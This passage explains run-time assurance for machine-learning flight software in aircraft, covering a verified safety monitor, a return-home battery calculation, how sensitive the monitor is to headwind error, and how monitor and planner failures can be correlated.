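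Aircraft that use machine learning face these obstacles whether or not they report their competence. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes machine learning functions in general as inferred from data instead of coded from requirements. The final report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) finds uncertainty about how to certify learned software with confidence. Self-assessment makes certification harder because the manufacturer has to justify both the aircraft's behaviour and the aircraft's prediction of how that behaviour will turn out.

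### How run-time assurance avoids trusting the learned part

Run-time assurance is the main alternative to certifying everything the learned software does. A simple, verified monitor switches control to a safe backup when the aircraft nears a limit. ASTM International's standard practice F3269 describes how to build such a system. It is voluntary unless an authority or an approval requires it.

For the flight to the site 6 km away, it could work as follows:

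1. An input manager checks that the position, airspeed, battery and wind data are recent and plausible.
2. The learned planner, which the standard treats as a complex function, proposes the next command.
3. A safety monitor works out whether the aircraft can still get home. It doesn't use the planner's confidence score.
4. While the answer is yes, a switch passes the planner's command to the autopilot.
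5. When the limit is near, the switch gives control to a recovery function, which turns the aircraft towards home by a simple, tested method.
6. The recovery function keeps control until the aircraft lands, or until it meets a stricter condition for handing control back. Without that condition, the two controllers could switch back and forth at the limit.

If $d$ is the distance home, $V$ the airspeed and $W$ the headwind on the way back, the monitor needs to turn the aircraft around before the remaining battery time falls below

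$$t_{\text{home}}=\frac{d}{V-W}$$

A real system would add time for the turn and a reserve for landing. If $W$ is as large as $V$, the aircraft can't get home, and the recovery function has to find somewhere else to land.

This calculation is short enough for engineers to examine every line, test it at the limits and show that it always finishes in time. The manufacturer no longer has to prove that the planner chooses good actions, only that the monitor and the recovery function keep bad ones from causing serious harm. The planner can change after approval, as long as it stays behind the same switch and can't put the aircraft in a state it can't recover from.

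A strong argument for using run-time assurance on an experimental aircraft is that it lets a team gather flight evidence about the learned software before anyone trusts it. Improving the confidence score would not make this possible.

### Its own limits depend on the wind

The monitor needs a value for $W$, and the gust front can make that value wrong. The table shows what happens when the real headwind is 12 m/s after the front passes but the monitor uses other values. The table leaves out the turn and the landing reserve.

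| Headwind the monitor assumes | Where it turns the aircraft back | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s, from the forecast | no early turn | lands 1.4 km short |
| 11 m/s | no early turn | lands 1.4 km short |
| 12 m/s | 4.8 km out | gets home with an empty battery |
| 13 m/s | 3.3 km out | gets home with about 9 minutes left |

An error of 1 m/s in wind speed is enough to lose the aircraft. The monitor is this sensitive because the headwind is close to the airspeed, so a small change in wind causes a large proportional change in ground speed. In the original 3 m/s wind, the same error would add less than a minute to the flight home.

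Assuming a headwind 1 m/s stronger than the aircraft measures would save the aircraft in this example. But if the real headwind were 11 m/s, the aircraft could only just complete the mission, and the same margin would make it turn back early. A larger margin protects against larger errors but makes the aircraft abandon more missions it could have completed.

Safety calculations can also underestimate risk if they assume that the monitor and the planner fail independently. Suppose the planner makes a dangerous choice on one flight in ten and the monitor fails on one in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives an accident on one flight in 10,000. But if every monitor failure happens in a gust front, and the planner always makes a dangerous choice in those fronts, the real rate is one in 1,000. A second source of wind data, such as a mast at the launch site, would make the two less likely to fail together,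 although a mast 6 km away could miss the front too.

The recovery itself may be unsafe. Returning home could take the aircraft through the worst of the storm, and circling could carry it downwind over people. For some fronts, the best option is to land early in an empty field, so the team has to choose suitable fields before the flight.

Even a perfect monitor would not replace competency self-assessment. A monitor detects when the aircraft must act immediately to stay safe, but the supervisor wants to know before launch whether the aircraft will photograph the site. An aircraft that automatically returned on every windy afternoon would have an excellent safety record but would fail to photograph the site on any of those flights.

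For now, it is probably most practical to use run-time assurance to protect people and the aircraft, and the competency report as advice about the mission. The manufacturer could then seek approval for a small monitor while gathering evidence about the report in service. But the operator would have to keep the fixed wind limit, because an advisory report would not justify flying in stronger wind, even at high reported confidence.
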